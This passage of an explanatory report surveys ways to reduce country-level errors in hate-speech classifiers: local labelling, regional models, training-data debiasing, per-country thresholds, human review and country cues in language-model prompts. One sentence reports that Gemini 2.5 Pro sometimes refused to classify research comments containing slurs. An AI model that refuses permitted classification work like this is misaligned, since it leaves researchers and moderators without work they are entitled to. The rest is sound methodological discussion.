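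## What reduces the differences

Statistical corrections can make a country's average more accurate, but they don't fix errors on individual posts, so they don't help someone whose harmless post a platform has removed. To reduce those errors, developers can train on local posts, change the training data, set a different threshold for each country or switch to a large language model.

### Local labels and local pretraining

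In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier trained on American posts that gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because the phrase contains a word spelled like an antisemitic insult. They tried to prevent such errors by using Nigerian tweets for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

The researchers collected 2.2 billion tweets for pretraining from users with a profile location in Nigeria. Four Nigerians from different ethnic groups then labelled tweets for fine-tuning, starting with 1,607 from keyword searches. To find hate speech that the keywords missed, the researchers trained a classifier on these tweets, ran it on 100 million tweets and labelled 100 of the high-scoring ones. They added the new labels to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. Of the hateful tweets they found this way, 72.5% contained none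 of the keywords.

They tested the classifiers on 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful:

| Pretraining | Labelled posts for fine-tuning | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual tweets (XLM-T) | American | 0.6 |
| Multilingual tweets (XLM-T) | Nigerian, only hate against Fulani herders | 3.3 |
| Multilingual tweets (XLM-T) | *NaijaHate* | 22.5 |
| 198 million Nigerian tweets | *NaijaHate* | 33.1 |
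| 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | *NaijaHate* | 33.7 |
| English tweets (BERTweet) | *NaijaHate* | 34.0 |
| Perspective API | not public | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 3.1 |

Labels helped most. Pretraining on Nigerian tweets added about 11 points to XLM-T's score, but BERTweet did just as well without it, probably because 77% of the Nigerian tweets are in English. A team with a small budget should therefore pay for labels first. The labels must also cover the right targets of hate, since the classifier trained only on hate against herders missed other kinds, such as misogyny.

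The sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain. The test tweets were also labelled by the same rules as the training data, which favours the locally trained classifiers. The Nigerian model in *HATEDAY* had the same advantage and did much worse when tweets were labelled under Twitter's policy instead.

Pretraining on local posts may help little without local labels. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes a model pretrained on New Zealand posts and fine-tuned on the American tweets that Sap and colleagues examined. The paper reports that the model detected hate only slightly better than chance.

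Fine-tuning can also help a language model recognise local prejudice. For *IndRegBias* (Panda, Anil and Shukla, 2026), six students labelled 25,000 Reddit and YouTube comments for stereotypes about Indian states and regions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.77 with no examples in the prompt, 0.82 with 50, and 0.90 after fine-tuning on 70% of the comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had an F1 of 0.76 with no examples, partly because it sometimes refused to classify comments containing slurs.

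The scores without examples are less impressive than they look, because 52% of the comments contain stereotypes and a program that labelled every comment as containing one would have an F1 of 0.69. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from learning the labelling rules, which count compliments such as "Himachalis are so sweet" as bias. Panda and colleagues split the comments at random, so comments from the same discussions probably appear in both the training and test data, and the gain could be smaller on new topics.

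Better local classifiers don't necessarily make countries easier to compare. For example, a gap between the results of separate Swedish and Hungarian sentiment classifiers may come from differences between the people who labelled the tweets.

### A separate model for each country

*Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter* (Tellez, Moctezuma and colleagues, 2021) describes models for 26 countries, built from about 800 million geotagged Spanish tweets. The models learned local vocabulary. For the blank in "I like to drink ___ in the morning", the Argentine model's top prediction was mate and the Mexican model's was coffee.

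Researchers tested simpler models, which represent each word by a fixed vector, by having them guess which of 15 emojis a tweet had contained. For each of 22 countries, they compared 22 national models and one trained on all the tweets. The local model came first in only seven countries, and its median rank was 6.5. It came 18th in El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua, where the researchers had far fewer tweets. The U.S. model had the best average rank, ahead of the model trained on all the tweets.

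The differences between models were often tiny, though Tellez and colleagues take the results as support for local models. On Mexican tweets, the best of the 23 models guessed the right emoji 43.4% of the time and the worst 42.3%. Guessing emojis is only loosely related to labelling sentiment, and the test didn't measure hate-speech detection. For a small country, data from a larger neighbour may be more useful than a separate model.

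### Removing false associations from the training data

Ghosh and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from treating harmless words such as "muslim" as signs of toxicity. They had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained a similar classifier on public comments with toxicity ratings. They used their detection method to select 120 words, then tried three remedies:

- **Deleting** every training comment that contained one of the words.
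- **Replacing** the words with a marker for an unknown word.
- **Balancing** the data by training further on comments in which each word appeared equally often in toxic and harmless comments.

The table shows the probability that a toxic comment without a given word scores higher than a harmless comment with it. Low values mean that the word causes false alarms.

| Kind of word | Before | Deleting | Replacing | Balancing |
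|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity terms such as "muslim" and "feminist" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Insults the classifier knows | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Insults it partly recognises | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Words with little effect on scores | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Results improved most for well-known insults, which would help people who quote an insult or use it with friends. Results for partly recognised insults improved only with balancing. For identity terms, the main target, results hardly changed with balancing and got worse with deleting and replacing. Deleting also lowered the classifier's overall F1 from 0.70 to 0.60, and replacing lowered it to 0.63, while balancing left it almost unchanged at 0.69.

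Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model already contained the associations, because the classifier was still biased against words that never appeared in the labelled comments. Deleting labelled comments also removes harmless ones about Muslims, which could have taught the classifier that "Muslim" is not an insult. The researchers didn't measure how the deletion affected any country's error rates.

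### A threshold for each country

Changing the threshold requires no retraining. It works well when a classifier's scores for one country are all too high or too low by the same amount. In the earlier example of language L, where every post's position was 0.5 too low, lowering the threshold by 0.5 would make both error rates equal to those for English.

It works less well when the classifier is worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in one country. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful in both countries:

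| | V, threshold 0.5 | W, threshold 0.5 | W, threshold 0.7 | W, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 90 | 45 | 144 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Predicted share | 12.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

With a threshold of 0.5 in both countries, harmless posts from W are twice as likely to be flagged as those from V. Raising W's threshold to 0.7 removes this difference, but it leaves the targets of hateful posts in W less protected, because half of those posts then stay up, compared with a fifth in V. Lowering W's threshold to 0.4 would give them the same protection as people in V, but the platform would wrongly remove 144 harmless posts instead of 45.

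A moderator must decide how much worse it is to miss a hateful post than to remove a harmless one, because measuring the classifier can't determine this. Of the three thresholds for W, 0.7 is best if missing a hateful post is twice as bad, 0.5 if it is five times as bad, and 0.4 if it is ten times as bad.

For researchers, the main risk is misleading readers of national statistics. The true share of hateful tweets is 10% in both countries, V and W, but W looks more hateful than V at a threshold of 0.5 and less hateful at 0.7. Adjusting W's threshold until its predicted share is 10% would work only until the true share changed. It is better to keep one threshold and correct each country's predicted share with human labels.

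Separate thresholds also need reliable country labels and enough labelled posts to estimate both error rates, which is hard when hate speech is rare. A user whose VPN makes them appear to be in another country would get that country's threshold.

### Adding human review

No threshold makes current hate-speech classifiers reliable enough to use without human review. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found no classifier, including GPT-5.1, that had both high precision and high recall in any of eight languages. But the best classifiers ranked half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, so people could review the top-ranked tweets first.

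The researchers simulated moderators who first reviewed tweets with high hate scores and many early likes, replies and shares. With the staff numbers that Twitter had reported, this review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The effect would have been meaningful in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. How well a platform protects people in different countries therefore depends on where it hires moderators as well as on its classifier.

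Preventing 80% of the engagement in English would cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would cost 7.9%. For Nigeria, *NaijaHate* estimated that reviewing the top 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hate. Only about one in ten of those tweets would be hateful. Catching 76% would require reviewing 92,000 a day, and about one in 350 of the additional tweets would be hateful.

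### Telling a language model the country

Large language models can label posts without training data from each country, and a developer can name a country in the instructions. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) tested how this affects hate-speech labels. They gave 4,826 English posts to five open models, first without a country and then with an instruction to "adopt the identity of someone from" a given country. They chose 12 countries that score poorly on human rights, women's rights or LGBTQ+ rights.

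| Model | Hateful posts missed, no country (%) | Hateful posts missed, with country (%) | Macro F1, no country | Macro F1, with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 71.4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0 | 30.7 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 42.4 | 31.8 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 mini | 7.7 | 6.1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Adding a country lowered every model's macro F1. Three models missed more hate, while DeepSeek and Phi-4 missed less but must have flagged more harmless posts, since their macro F1 still fell.

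When told to answer as someone from a particular country, Llama missed between 62% (Uganda) and 80% (Cuba) of hateful posts for 11 of the 12 countries. It missed 92% for North Korea, but seems to have given usable answers for fewer than half of the hateful posts. It missed 32% when given no identity, so most of the increase occurred whichever country was named. Piot and colleagues didn't test an identity without a country, so some of the increase may come from asking the model to play a role. Telling a model where a post's author lives might have a different effect from telling it to answer as someone from there.

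The percentages also depend on questionable labels. The researchers read 100 of the posts labelled hateful that their retrained models had missed, and doubted 74 of the labels, including the one for "I hate racist people very much". Doubtful labels make the miss rates unreliable as measures of accuracy, but they don't explain why the same model classified the same posts differently when given a country.

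To reduce these differences, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on 19,306 labelled posts. If L₁ is the usual training loss without a country and L₂ the loss with one, they minimised

loss = (1 + α) × (L₁ + L₂) / 2

where α is positive if the model was right without the country but wrong with it, or gave an invalid answer, and zero otherwise. They used only four countries for this training. Llama's miss rate fell from 67% to 33% for Afghanistan, which was one of the four, and from 62% to about 25% for Nigeria and Uganda, which weren't. But it stayed above 65% for Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia. Nemo's macro F1 with a country hardly changed.

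This method teaches a model to give the same answer for every country, even when a word is a slur in only one of them. That suits a platform with a single worldwide rule, but not a researcher who wants local judgements. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that geographical cues brought two language models' labels closer to regional ones, but *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that models made poor use of information about labellers' backgrounds. Whether mentioning a country helps therefore depends on the model and on whose labels count as correct.

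### Questions about regions are a different test

Most tests of regional bias in more recent models have used other tasks. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models a user's location along with unrelated requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". Without a location, at most 0.04% of the answers to open-ended questions mentioned a place the researchers were looking for. With a location, the share rose to as much as 31.7% for Llama 3.1, 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even a profile with the location "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to as much as 2.9%, so the format of the instructions matters as well as the country.

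Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to choose between people who differed only in which part of China they came from. In 20 of 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. This shows consistent preferences but not necessarily strong ones, because a model that always broke ties in the same order would get the same result. The task also forced the models to pick someone. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests from July to September 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided choosing a region in 75 of 100 such questions, while GPT-3.5 did so in 5.

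These studies can't show whether newer models reduce classifier bias, because a model that prefers job applicants from Shanghai may still label tweets from every region equally well, and one without that preference may still misread local slang. Rajiv and colleagues tested 2026 models on sentiment, but compared French and Japanese reviews rather than posts from different countries. There appears to be no published test of sentiment or hate labelling by country for a model released in 2026.

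Researchers could run such a test for hate speech on the labelled tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They could give a model each tweet with no country, the correct country and a wrong one, then compare its true and false positive rates.
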